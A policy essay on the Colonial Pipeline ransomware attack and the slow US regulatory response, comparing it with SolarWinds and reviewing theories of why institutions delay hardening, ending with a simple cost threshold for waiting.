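Officials had to divide their attention between physical and cyber attacks. Environmental activists forced five crude oil pipelines to shut down in October 2016, and others cut holes in an unfinished pipeline with blowtorches the next year. TSA inspected sites mainly for physical security. All four pipeline associations that GAO interviewed for a 2019 report said their members understood the federal agencies' roles in a physical incident better than in a cyber incident. Officials had built their programme around a real threat, as they had with counterfeit parts before SolarWinds.

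They also lacked good figures. Critical infrastructure companies reported 796 cyber incidents to the Department of Homeland Security from 2013 to 2015, 35% of them in the energy sector. Reporting was voluntary, and the department did not publish separate figures for pipelines, so people outside the government could not tell from these figures whether attacks on pipelines were rising.

### One employee, then six, then five

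TSA's Pipeline Security Branch had the equivalent of 14 full-time staff in fiscal years 2012 and 2013, and one in 2014. According to GAO, it had six from 2015 to 2018. FCW's *TSA's pipeline security team has five employees* (2019) reported that it had five in early 2019. More than 3,000 companies operate pipelines in the United States. TSA planned to move some of its surface transport inspectors to pipeline work, but it had not decided how many, and they would first need special training.

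In December 2018 GAO published an audit of TSA's pipeline security programme and made ten recommendations. It found that at least 34 of the 100 most critical pipeline systems had identified no critical facilities. TSA used operators' own lists to choose which sites to inspect, so an operator with an empty list had no sites for inspectors to visit. GAO attributed the empty lists partly to unclear definitions in TSA's guidelines.

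GAO found similar problems in TSA's other tools. TSA ranked pipelines by risk with a model last updated in 2014, which used 2010 figures for the amount of fuel each system carried. The model gave every pipeline the same threat score; officials said they had too little information to distinguish between them. TSA had also gone five years without recording whether operators followed the advice it gave them after reviewing their policies. GAO had made recommendations about such tracking in 2010 and closed them as implemented in 2012, but the tracking stopped about a year later.

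The Department of Homeland Security agreed with all ten recommendations. TSA acted on them slowly but, by the standard of federal audits, fairly thoroughly. It clarified the definition of a critical facility in December 2020, two years after the audit. By June 2021 it had carried out 12 of the 15 recommendations from GAO's 2018 and 2019 reports. The last two recommendations from 2018, on the risk model's data and an outside review of the model, stayed open for five years, until GAO received TSA's evidence in December 2023.

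Even if TSA had followed all of GAO's recommendations, Colonial could still have ignored the guidelines, because GAO had asked TSA to run its voluntary programme better, not to make it compulsory. The guidelines also omitted several known protections against ransomware and other current threats, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Gordon, 2021), testimony that GAO's Leslie Gordon gave to a Senate committee under the same title as the 2018 report. TSA had revised the guidelines only one month before the attack.

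TSA had asked Colonial to undergo a voluntary review of its cybersecurity, and Colonial had put it off. Joseph Blount, the company's chief executive, told Congress in June 2021 that the pandemic and an office move had caused the delay, and that the review was due in July. Colonial had never refused the review, but a voluntary review has no deadline. Even if no operator ever declined one, a given company's network might not have been examined recently.

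A review might not have helped, because the intruders came in through a single forgotten account that reviewers might easily have missed. But a reviewer who asked whether every remote connection needed a second proof of identity might have led the company to find the account.

### The attack and the shutdown

On 29 April 2021 someone logged in to Colonial's network with the password to an old remote-access account that the company no longer meant to use. The account did not require multifactor authentication. The intruders copied data and then ran DarkSide, ransomware that its developers rented to other criminals. Early on 7 May an employee found the ransom note. The intruders were inside for about eight days before being noticed, far less time than the SolarWinds spies, because extortionists have to reveal themselves to demand a ransom.

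Colonial, not the attackers, shut down the pipeline. According to a CISA and FBI alert that Gordon cites, DarkSide attacked the company's business network, and Colonial then disconnected some of the pipeline's control systems to keep the intruders out of them. This stopped all pipeline operations. As of 11 May, the two agencies had no sign that the intruders had reached the control systems. Colonial restarted the pipeline on 12 May and needed several more days to restore normal supplies.

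CNN reported another explanation at the time, from people familiar with the matter. They said the ransomware had disabled the billing system and Colonial worried that it could not charge customers for their fuel. The two accounts are compatible, but they imply different remedies. A reliable barrier between the business and control networks might have let Colonial keep pumping if it feared that the attack would spread, but if it could not send bills, it needed a spare billing system.

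Blount approved a ransom of 75 bitcoin, worth about $4.4 million, and Colonial paid it the day after the attack. In June the Justice Department recovered 63.7 of the bitcoin, by then worth only about $2.3 million because the price had fallen. A group that wanted a few million dollars had cut off a large part of the East Coast's fuel, apparently without intending to. The attack was a warning that a hostile state might do the same on purpose and for longer.

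### Two directives in eleven weeks

TSA announced its first security directive on 27 May, 20 days after Colonial discovered the attack. Operators that TSA had designated as critical had to name a cybersecurity coordinator and report incidents to CISA. They also had to compare their practices with TSA's guidelines, plan how to close any gaps, and report the results by the end of June.

The directive came quickly but required little. It made operators measure themselves against guidelines that omitted known protections against ransomware, and it did not order them to adopt any of those protections. It mainly gave the government information it had lacked. An operator could have fully complied and still had an old account like the one at Colonial.

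The second directive, announced on 20 July and effective six days later, ordered the hardening itself. It required specific measures against ransomware and other known threats, a plan for recovering from an attack, and a yearly review of the design of the company's network defences. TSA announced it 74 days after the attack, which is a fairer measure of how long the decision to harden took. On the same day, CISA and the FBI published an alert on the gas pipeline intrusions of 2011 to 2013 and attributed them to China.

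TSA classed the details of the second directive's requirements as sensitive, so outsiders could not judge them. The industry's trade associations complained that TSA had not consulted companies enough and that the measures were too rigid for systems that differ between companies. TSA let operators propose alternatives and received more than 380 requests, a number it called unprecedented. The Congressional Research Service reports that TSA knew of no case in which a requirement had disrupted operations.

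The requests suggest that many of the measures suited the companies badly, and that the companies took the order seriously, because they could have ignored voluntary guidelines without asking to be excused. TSA revised the second directive on 21 July 2022. The new version set outcomes and let each company choose how to reach them. The Natural Gas Council had praised this flexibility in 2018, but operators now had to comply. The directive required them to separate business networks from control networks, monitor their systems continuously, install patches promptly and audit their own defences. Separating the networks would have addressed the fear that led Colonial to disconnect its control systems. TSA also made the text public.

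The quick order was therefore partly wrong, and TSA corrected it within a year. Both directives expired after twelve months, so TSA had to reconsider them. Without an end date, the mistakes might have lasted much longer.

TSA issued the directives under its emergency powers. Some companies objected to this too, because a normal regulation would have given them more chance to comment. The attack led TSA to compel operators, but it used directives, which were faster than the regulations Congress had provided for pipelines in 2007.

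### Compliance and the permanent rule

An order hardens pipelines only if companies carry it out, and TSA had little experience of checking whether they did. In May 2021, the month of the attack, TSA completed a staffing assessment that GAO had called for in 2018. It found that the agency lacked people with cybersecurity skills and needed 41% more staff for its pipeline mission. TSA's pipeline branch had 34 employees in June 2021, nearly seven times as many as in early 2019, but its job had changed from offering advice to enforcing orders.

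In September 2023, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported on how TSA had implemented the 2021 directives. His main criticism was that TSA needed to track operators' progress better and follow up with them. GAO had criticised TSA's record-keeping in 2018, when the programme was voluntary. The weakness mattered more once the measures were compulsory, because TSA needed to know which operators had complied in order to enforce them.

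The review examined TSA's supervision and did not test the pipelines' defences. There is no public measure of how many critical pipelines an attacker could still get into. The revised directive requires operators to assess their own defences, but TSA keeps what they submit confidential. This is sensible, since a list of weaknesses would help attackers, but it means that nobody outside TSA and the companies can see when the implementation lag ends.

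In November 2024 TSA proposed a permanent rule that would require the larger pipeline and railway operators to run cybersecurity programmes, three and a half years after the attack and more than seventeen years after the 2007 law. The proposal is not binding. Until TSA issues a final rule, the operators' duties depend on directives that it has to renew each year, and a future administration could end those duties by letting the directives lapse.

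### A reporting law without a rule

The first directive covered reporting by a small group of pipeline companies. Elsewhere, the government still relied mostly on companies to report attacks voluntarily. Congress set out to change this with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which became law in March 2022, ten months after the pipeline attack and about three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the law to concerns that arose after SolarWinds and Colonial, and adds that the invasion made the matter more urgent.

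The act requires companies in critical sectors to report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. These duties begin only after CISA issues a rule that defines who must report and what counts as substantial. Congress gave CISA two years to propose the rule and another eighteen months to finish it.

CISA published its proposed rule in April 2024, a few weeks late. It then missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September* (2026). A Department of Homeland Security shutdown in spring 2026 delayed CISA's meetings with companies until June. CISA set a new target of September and missed that too.

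On 1 October 2026 CISA sent the final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations. It was still under review on 11 November, according to federal regulatory records cited in MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), and its final terms and effective date were unknown. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), the rule will probably take effect in early 2027, which would be more than five and a half years after the attack.

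TSA's first directive, issued 20 days after the attack, required pipeline operators to report incidents to CISA, and they had been doing so since the summer of 2021. The same basic requirement took more than five years to reach everyone else.

The main reason is the number of companies affected. CISA estimated that its proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026), while TSA was dealing with the operators of the most critical pipelines, whom it already knew. CISA also had to publish a draft and consider comments, many of which asked for lighter duties, clearer definitions and less overlap with other agencies' reporting rules. The complaint about overlap is fair, since the Congressional Research Service had pointed in 2022 to possible conflict with TSA's own reporting deadline, which TSA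 had just lengthened to 24 hours. The proposal would let a report to another agency count if that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA.

These reasons explain a slow rule better than a missed deadline, because Congress knew about the sectors and the existing duties when it allowed three and a half years. The delay matters because incident reports are one way for the government to learn that attackers have a new method. As CISA's Chris Butera put it, "one organization's detection is another's protection". Until the rule takes effect, CISA depends on voluntary reports from outside the federal government and on the few sectors with their own rules. On 9 November it introduced a more detailed reporting form, which may improve the reports it receives but does not require any more companies to report.

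### The lags, with dates

The recognition lag is harder to date for Colonial Pipeline than for SolarWinds. TSA had accepted long before 2021 that hackers threatened pipelines, since it wrote cybersecurity into its guidelines. In December 2018 its parent department agreed with GAO that TSA's pipeline security programme was weak. But TSA had apparently not accepted that it must compel companies to protect themselves, and the first official document to show that it had was the directive of 27 May 2021. Acceptance and decision therefore both came within 20 days of the attack.

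If the department accepted the need to act when it agreed with GAO, the decision lag was almost two and a half years. On that view, the attack taught officials little but made them use a power they already had against a threat they already recognised. The table uses the day of the attack as the date of acceptance and gives the alternative in a separate row.

| Lag | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
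| Detection | 29 April 2021, intruders log in | 7 May 2021, Colonial finds the ransom note | 8 days |
| Unused authority | August 2007, pipeline law | 27 May 2021, first directive | Nearly 14 years |
| Recognition, intrusions into pipelines | April 2012, official report | 7 May 2021 | About 9 years |
| Recognition, ransomware that stops gas or fuel supply | February 2020, CISA's report on the compression facility | 7 May 2021 | About 15 months |
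| Decision, to report incidents and assess gaps | 7 May 2021 | 27 May 2021 | 20 days |
| Decision, to adopt protective measures | 7 May 2021 | 20 July 2021, second directive | 74 days |
| Decision, if acceptance dates from GAO's audit | December 2018 | 27 May 2021 | 2 years 5 months |
| Implementation, to a permanent pipeline rule | 20 July 2021 | Proposed November 2024 | Over 3 years, unfinished |
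| Implementation, to defences that work in practice | 20 July 2021 | Not established | Unknown |
| Reporting law, from the attack | 7 May 2021 | March 2022 | 10 months |
| Reporting rule, from law to proposal | March 2022 | April 2024 | About 25 months |
| Reporting rule, from proposal to White House review | April 2024 | 1 October 2026 | Almost 30 months |

### Comparison with SolarWinds

The government issued its first order to harden sooner after Colonial than after SolarWinds. TSA's protective measures came 74 days after the Colonial attack, while Executive Order 14028 came 150 days after CISA's emergency directive on SolarWinds. TSA was also giving orders to private companies, which is usually harder than giving orders to federal agencies.

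The queues at filling stations probably helped speed the government's response to the Colonial Pipeline attack, but two cases, Colonial and the Orion compromise, are too few to separate the effect of visible disruption from other differences. TSA already had an emergency power that covered pipelines and a list of the most important operators. CISA had a similar power over federal agencies and used it as soon as the Orion compromise became public. After both attacks, agencies that already held a suitable power acted within days or weeks, while schemes the government had to design from scratch, such as those for software attestations and incident reports, took years.

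SolarWinds became public five weeks before a change of president, so the new administration had to appoint its officials before dealing with it. By the time of the Colonial attack, those officials had spent months on cybersecurity, and the government may have responded quickly in May 2021 partly because of SolarWinds.

| | SolarWinds | Colonial Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility: time undetected | 14 or 22 months | 8 days |
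| Visibility: harm | Stolen information, at nine federal agencies among others | Pipeline shut for five days; petrol shortages across the south-east |
| Warning: general | GAO reports on supply chains from March 2012 | Intrusions into gas pipelines, reported April 2012 |
| Warning: closest precedent | NotPetya, June 2017 | Ransomware at a gas compression facility, reported February 2020 |
| Speed: first order to harden | 150 days after the emergency directive | 74 days after the attack; a reporting order after 20 |
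| Speed: slowest part | Attestation form, 39 months after the attack became public | Incident-reporting rule, still under review after more than five years |
| Result: whom the orders bound | Federal agencies and, through purchasing, their suppliers | Pipeline operators that TSA designated as critical |
| Result: what remains | Guidance and standards; attestations optional since January 2026 | Directives subject to yearly renewal; permanent rule proposed in November 2024 |
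| Result: proof that attacks are now harder | None published | None published |

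## Why do institutions wait for a damaging attack?

Before SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline, federal officials had years of warnings, some of them specific, but ordered protective measures only after the attacks had succeeded. Research on other kinds of disaster offers four explanations for such delays. True warnings are hard to pick out among false ones, politicians can attend to only a few problems at a time, voters and markets give little reward for prevention, and people who escape harm by luck often become bolder. These explanations have different implications for which attacks will lead an institution to harden, so the two cyber cases are a weak test of them.

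### Signals, noise and false alarms

Roberta Wohlstetter, an American historian, gave the classic account of missed warnings in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She borrowed two terms from communications engineering. A signal is evidence that points to a particular danger, and noise is the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages in 1941, and Wohlstetter concluded that the government had enough evidence of the danger but could not pick it out from the noise.

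In one intercepted message, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships lay in each. After the attack, this looked like a request for a target map. At the time, Tokyo was also asking for reports on ships at Manila, Panama and other ports, and analysts took the message for another such request.

Washington warned its commanders in Hawaii on 27 November 1941 that war might be close. Walter Short, who commanded the Army there, expected sabotage, so he parked his aircraft close together to make them easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb. He told Washington that he had prepared against sabotage, and nobody there corrected him. In his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*, the economist Thomas Schelling called this kind of failure "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather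 than likely".

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the American political scientist Richard Betts argued that the leaders who receive intelligence analysis make the worst mistakes most often, while analysts sometimes make them and the people who collect the intelligence seldom do. Leaders have to weigh a warning against the drawbacks of acting on it, and the evidence usually has an innocent explanation too. Betts thought more sensitive warning systems would not solve this, because they also produce more false alarms, and leaders who have heard many false alarms stop responding.

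A made-up example shows how quickly false alarms can outnumber true ones. Suppose one suspicious pattern in a hundred precedes a real attack, and a warning system flags 90% of those patterns and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 patterns, it raises 9 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so about 15% of its alarms are true. If its operators lower the threshold so that it flags 99% of the patterns that precede attacks and 20% of the harmless ones, only about 5% of its alarms are true. Officials can therefore reasonably learn to distrust the alarms even when the system works as designed.

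*Surprise Attack* (Betts, 1982) describes how Israel's army partly mobilised in May 1973 because Egypt seemed about to attack. No attack came. In October Egypt massed troops again, under cover of an exercise, and Israel's government delayed full mobilisation until the morning of the attack. False alarms can cause the same kind of delay within a single hour. On the morning of the Pearl Harbor attack, an American destroyer reported that it had attacked a submarine near the harbour entrance. Admiral Husband Kimmel, the fleet's commander, later testified that he had waited for confirmation because there had been so many false reports of submarines.

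Evidence from larger numbers of people is mixed. In 1996 Hurricane Bertha threatened South Carolina but struck North Carolina, and Hurricane Fran followed the same year. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study in which Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect among people who had evacuated unnecessarily for Bertha. They found none, and the unnecessary evacuations played only a minor part in people's decisions about Fran. However, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where more of the past warnings had been false. Both findings could be right if one false alarm does little harm but years of them reduce trust, though neither study tested that.

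If noise is the main cause of delay, damage should matter only because it removes doubt that an attack occurred. A small but well-documented attack should then be enough to make an institution harden its defenses.

SolarWinds fits this account in part. Officials who heard "supply-chain risk" thought of counterfeit parts and Chinese equipment, much as Short heard a war warning and thought of saboteurs. Federal agencies had also received thousands of cybersecurity recommendations from GAO, and even if all were sound, an agency could hardly tell which would matter most. But by 2019 security researchers had publicly documented three attacks through tampered software. These left little doubt about the method, yet no general hardening followed.

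The account explains the Colonial Pipeline attack less well. TSA did have trouble with noise, since its risk model gave every pipeline the same threat score. But nobody in charge doubted that hackers threatened pipelines, and the Department of Homeland Security had agreed with GAO's criticisms more than two years before the attack.

These studies are also prone to hindsight and selection bias. A historian who knows that an attack happened can easily pick out the signals that pointed to it, and writers on surprise attack mostly choose cases in which warning failed. Successful warnings leave fewer traces, because an attacker may never strike a prepared target.

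### Political attention and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon wanted to know why governments take up an idea after ignoring it for years. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he drew on 247 interviews with people in and around the American government, mostly about health and transport. He described three largely independent "streams". The first is problems, meaning conditions that people have come to think the government should deal with. The second is proposals, which specialists develop and revise over many years. The third is politics, including elections, changes of administration and the public mood.

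In Kingdon's account, a policy window is a short period in which advocates can join a problem, a proposal and favorable political conditions. A disaster or a new president opens the window. Someone who has promoted a proposal for years then presents it as the answer to the problem now getting attention. The window closes when attention moves on or officials feel they have dealt with the matter. Kingdon thought that a disaster seldom opens a window by itself. It has to confirm something people already suspected, draw attention to a wider problem, or come on top of similar events.

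In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland tested which disasters have this effect. He defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or suggests greater harm to come. The harm must also fall mainly on one place or community, and the public and policymakers must learn of the event at about the same time. He compared how Congress discussed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

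After earthquakes, seismologists and engineers went to Congress to argue for research and safer buildings. Hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates, and the discussion after them focused much more on relief. Birkland attributed the difference largely to the organised experts, since both kinds of disaster met his definition. Oil spills show that having a proposal ready also helps. Congress had argued about an oil spill law for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

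Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) covers aviation security, among other subjects. After TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in July 1996, many people suspected a bomb. A commission under Vice-President Al Gore recommended tighter airport security, and Congress passed security measures that autumn. Investigators later concluded that vapour in a fuel tank had exploded. The opportunity to pass the measures arose because people suspected a bomb and because advocates of tighter security already had proposals ready.

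On this account, an attack leads to hardening if it is sudden and public and organised specialists already have a proposal. We would then expect the measures adopted to resemble that proposal, and the hardening work to slow once attention moves on.

The Colonial Pipeline attack fits this pattern closely. Drivers across the south-east could not buy petrol, TSA already had guidelines and an emergency power, and GAO had criticised the pipeline programme for years. The ransomware attack on a gas compression facility in February 2020 was similar but got none of the publicity. CISA did not name the victim, and no policy window opened.

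The response to SolarWinds also fits Kingdon's account. NIST had published its description of zero-trust networks in August 2020, four months before the attack became public, and zero trust became a central part of Executive Order 14028. A new administration also took office in January 2021, the kind of political change Kingdon describes. Work then slowed, as he would expect, most visibly on the attestation form.

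SolarWinds fits Birkland's definition even though it caused no disruption that ordinary people could feel. The definition allows for harm to a community of interest, which here included the federal government. Officials whose own email may have been read don't need public pressure to care about an attack.

NotPetya is harder to explain. The attack was sudden and public, a White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion, and the victims included large American companies. Yet it opened no policy window for the security of software updates. Perhaps no organised group had a proposal ready, or Americans saw the attack as part of a war in Ukraine, but nobody could have derived either explanation from Kingdon's theory in June 2017. The theory describes past decisions well but is poor at predicting new ones, and Kingdon himself gave chance a large role.

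### What voters reward

Even a government that had read the warnings correctly and had a proposal ready might neglect prevention, because prevention wins no votes. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested this on the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Healy and Malhotra combined each county's election results with federal spending there and damage from storms, floods, earthquakes and fires in the three years before each election. They classed programmes such as payments for lost crops as relief, and programmes such as flood control, firefighter training and hurricane planning as preparedness.

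In simplified form, they estimated this equation:

Vote = β₁ × Damage + β₂ × Relief + β₃ × Preparedness + β₄ × Previous vote + county effect + year effect

"Vote" is the share of the county's vote won by the president's party. Spending and damage enter as the logarithm of dollars per person plus one, so that a few enormous disasters do not dominate the results. The county effect controls for anything permanent about a place, such as being flood-prone and always voting Republican. The year effect controls for anything that affected the whole country, such as a recession. The remaining variation shows whether a county's vote changed when its spending rose or fell relative to the rest of the country.

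Relief spending won votes for the president's party. In the fuller version of the model, the coefficient on relief, β₂, was 0.454 with a standard error of 0.133. If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Healy and Malhotra estimate that one extra vote cost about $27,000. The coefficient on preparedness spending, β₃, was −0.136 with a standard error of 0.104, which is indistinguishable from zero. Even the upper end of its margin of error is only about a seventh of the relief coefficient.

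Voters lost a good deal as a result. Each dollar of preparedness spending prevented an estimated $7.37 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 over its lifetime, after allowing for interest and wear. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Adding $1 per person to preparedness in the 2000 cycle would have cost about $291 million and produced an estimated net gain of about $4 billion.

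These dollar values are less certain than the voting result. The standard error of the $7.37 estimate implies a range of roughly $1.60 to $13. The figures are also averages, and Healy and Malhotra point out that the next project would probably save less than the most urgent ones already had.

They also tested several explanations for the voters' behaviour. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no more votes than others, which is evidence against the idea that voters cannot tell which president deserves credit for a levee. Spending in the last year had about the same effect as spending over three, which is evidence against the idea that voters remember only the last year. Large preparedness projects did no better than small ones. Voters did reward direct payments to individuals, but not collective relief such as clearing debris. This difference cannot settle why preparedness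 fails to win votes, because only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals.

Voters may not be myopic. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2018) argue in a theoretical paper, *Learning about Voter Rationality*, that voters' reactions to a disaster can be rational because it gives them a chance to learn about the people in office. By the same reasoning, voters may reward relief because they can see whether it arrived and was well run, while they cannot judge a flood defence before a flood. This is a fair defence of voters, but politicians face the same incentive whether voters are short-sighted or poorly informed.

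If this explanation is right, ordinary attacks should bring help for victims but little hardening. Healy and Malhotra found this pattern for natural disasters. When damage in a county rose by 1%, relief rose by about 0.07%, while preparedness did not change significantly. Only an exceptional event should make prevention popular, and only briefly. In January 2005, Californian experts called the flood risk in the state's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb". In 2006, after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control. Even in Los Angeles County, which most of the work would not protect, 67% voted for it. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents ranked repairing the levees and pumps among the top two priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters ranked flood protection as the top concern.

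Washington first responded to the fuel shortage of May 2021 with relief. Two days after Colonial Pipeline found the ransom note, the Department of Transportation relaxed limits on driving hours for lorries carrying fuel in 17 states. TSA ordered compulsory protective measures that July. The SolarWinds attack had caused no shortages, but Biden still signed a long, technical executive order on cybersecurity that probably won him few votes.

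The voting study transfers poorly, perhaps partly because it measures federal spending. Orders to pipeline operators cost the government little, because the operators pay.

### Who pays and who gets hurt

The same gap between cost and benefit exists inside companies. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that security often fails because the people who could protect a system do not bear the losses. In his example of cash machine fraud, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible, so the banks grew careless. American banks spent less on security and suffered less fraud.

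Drivers, airlines and filling stations across several states suffered most of the harm from the Colonial shutdown, and none of them had any control over the old remote-access account involved. The SolarWinds attack also mostly harmed others, since the spies were after the company's customers' secrets. By this explanation, a company hardens its systems when an attack hurts the company itself, or when somebody makes it pay for harm to others. That accounts well for why neither company had done more beforehand. It explains less about the timing of the government's response, because the division between those who pay for security and those harmed when it fails was the same in 2018 as in 2021.

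Companies do bear some of the harm, through lost customers, lawsuits and embarrassment for executives. Colonial Pipeline paid a ransom and lost five days of business. How much the risk of such losses encourages prevention depends on whether managers expect an attack.

### Near misses

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University have studied for years what people conclude from near misses.

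Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, proposed that organisations learn little from near misses because managers count them as successes. In one experiment, participants judged the manager of a spacecraft mission that had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one.

*How to Avoid Catastrophe* (Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, *Harvard Business Review*, 2011) describes another experiment, which put participants in charge of a Mars rover. They were told that there was a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm, and that driving through one carried a 40% risk of catastrophic wheel failure. The researchers also told half of them that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three quarters of that half drove on, compared with 13% of the others. Both groups knew that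 the risk was 40%, so the earlier escapes had changed how people felt about the risk without changing their estimate of it.

Relaxing after a lucky escape is more clearly a mistake when the risk is well known. The experimenters fixed the risk at 40%, so past luck should have made no difference. Real managers have to estimate the risk, and past escapes can inform their estimate. A rover with a true 40% risk would survive three storms in a row only about one time in five, so three survivals are some evidence that the risk is lower. A manager may reasonably relax a little after several escapes, but not as much as these participants did.

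The pattern also appears with hurricanes. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found that people who knew about earlier near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance. People with a professional interest in risk responded the same way as the general public.

A near miss can make people more careful or less careful, depending on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) distinguishes two interpretations. People who see a disaster that did not happen conclude that they are safe (a resilient near miss), while people who see a disaster that almost happened conclude that they are exposed (a vulnerable near miss). The researchers described hazards to participants, varied the information about earlier near misses, and asked what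 the participants would do. In scenarios about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, the resilient version led to riskier choices, and information about the harm that had nearly occurred counteracted this effect.

Most of this evidence comes from people imagining a hazard. Reinhardt, in *Imagining Worse than Reality*, found that people reacted more strongly to hypothetical hurricanes than to real ones, so the size of the effects may not carry over. The direction may not always carry over either. In one of the two computer security experiments in *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas*, people with a previous near miss chose the safer response more often when the choices were framed as gains.

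According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, NASA was better at recognising near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. Leaders can therefore influence how people interpret a near miss.

The near-miss research implies that a cyber intrusion with no visible damage may delay hardening, while one that makes the possible damage vivid should speed it up. The compression facility attack fits the first case. CISA reported that the operator never lost control of its operations and shut the plant down deliberately, which a pipeline manager could read as proof that the safeguards worked. Colonial also shut down deliberately, but filling stations then ran out of fuel, so no one could call that shutdown a success.

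SolarWinds fits the theory less neatly. The spies could have destroyed data and apparently chose not to, so the victims were spared by an enemy's restraint rather than by ordinary luck. The attack could still be read as a sign of either resilience or vulnerability. Officials saw vulnerability, probably because the victims included FireEye and several government departments, so nobody could claim that the defences had held. This case shows a weakness in the theory, which can fit any outcome if researchers decide whether an escape was "resilient" or "vulnerable" after seeing how people responded.

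### Where the explanations conflict

The accounts disagree most sharply about small attacks. For Wohlstetter and Betts, a small attack is a clearer signal than any memo and should shorten the delay before the institution accepts the threat. According to the near-miss research, a small attack that does little harm can lengthen that delay by reassuring people. Neither the three public cases of tampered software from 2017 to 2019 nor the compression facility incident led to compulsory protection. That counts against a simple version of the signal account, but it doesn't show that anyone felt reassured. Officials may have understood the events correctly but seen no political opportunity or reward for acting.

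False alarms and near misses are also hard to tell apart in practice, because both begin with a warning and end with little or no damage. When an attack fails for unknown reasons, officials often can't tell which it was. A false alarm shows that the warning system is less reliable than it seemed, whereas in a near miss the warning was right and luck prevented the damage. An institution that mistakes a near miss for a false alarm will distrust the next warning when it should trust it more.

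Kingdon and Birkland disagree with Healy and Malhotra's voting study about the effects of disasters. Birkland argues that a disaster can bring lasting improvements if organised experts are ready, while Healy and Malhotra's county data show more relief after damage but no significant change in preparedness. Both can be true if only rare events open policy windows, because an average over thousands of counties would hide the effect of an event like Katrina. In that case, most damaging attacks will not lead to hardening, and a moderately harmful one may produce only help for its victims.

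Officials may fully understand a danger and still spend the money elsewhere because of their incentives. Near misses may instead lead them to misjudge the danger, even when they have no election to win. The experiments support this second explanation, since participants had no voters to please and risk specialists showed the same effect as everyone else. Tinsley accepts that bad leadership is sometimes at fault when organisations fail to learn, but also sees more basic psychological causes.

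Incentives and attention explain the Colonial case better than ignorance or misjudgement do, because the department had accepted GAO's criticism in 2018 and TSA had held the necessary power long before then. Wohlstetter's explanation is more plausible for SolarWinds, because officials had prepared for a different kind of supply-chain attack. A better test would need records from before the attacks in which TSA officials explained how they interpreted the incident at the compression facility and why they issued no order in the following fifteen months.

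## When is waiting for evidence the right choice?

No institution can harden against every threat that someone has described, and one that treated every warning as urgent would spend much of its money defending against attacks that never came. Some delay is therefore sensible. Economists and computer scientists have tried to work out how much, and in their models waiting is the right choice more often than most security advice suggests.

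### A threshold for waiting

Suppose an institution hears of a new threat that is real with probability p. Hardening costs I and stops the threat completely from the day the institution pays for it. If the threat is real and the institution has not hardened, it loses L during the coming year. Suppose also that by waiting a year, the institution will know whether the threat is real.

Hardening now costs I in every case. Waiting costs nothing if the threat turns out not to be real. If it is real, the institution loses L and then pays I anyway. The expected cost of waiting is p × (I + L), so waiting is cheaper only if

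p < I / (I + L)

Suppose hardening costs $10 million, and a year's delay would lose $40 million if the hardening turns out to be needed. In that case, waiting costs $50 million, including the later hardening, so the threshold for acting now is 10/50, or 20%. An official who puts the chance at 10% should wait, because waiting costs $5 million on average, half the price of hardening now. If the delay would lose $990 million, the threshold is 1%, and the same official should harden at once, because waiting costs $100 million on average.

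Officials can apply a threshold of 20% with only a rough forecast. To wait under a threshold of 1%, they must be confident that the chance of an attack is below 1% and not, say, 3%. Few forecasts are that precise, and AISI's failed prediction about its own test network is a reason to doubt those presented as precise.

The threshold also depends on whose losses count. Suppose a $100,000 audit could have found Colonial Pipeline's forgotten remote-access account. If the company counted only the $4.4 million ransom, it should have skipped the audit only if the chance of such a break-in that year was below about 2.3%. Including everyone else's losses lowers the threshold further, so waiting may be rational for a company even when a government should require it to act.

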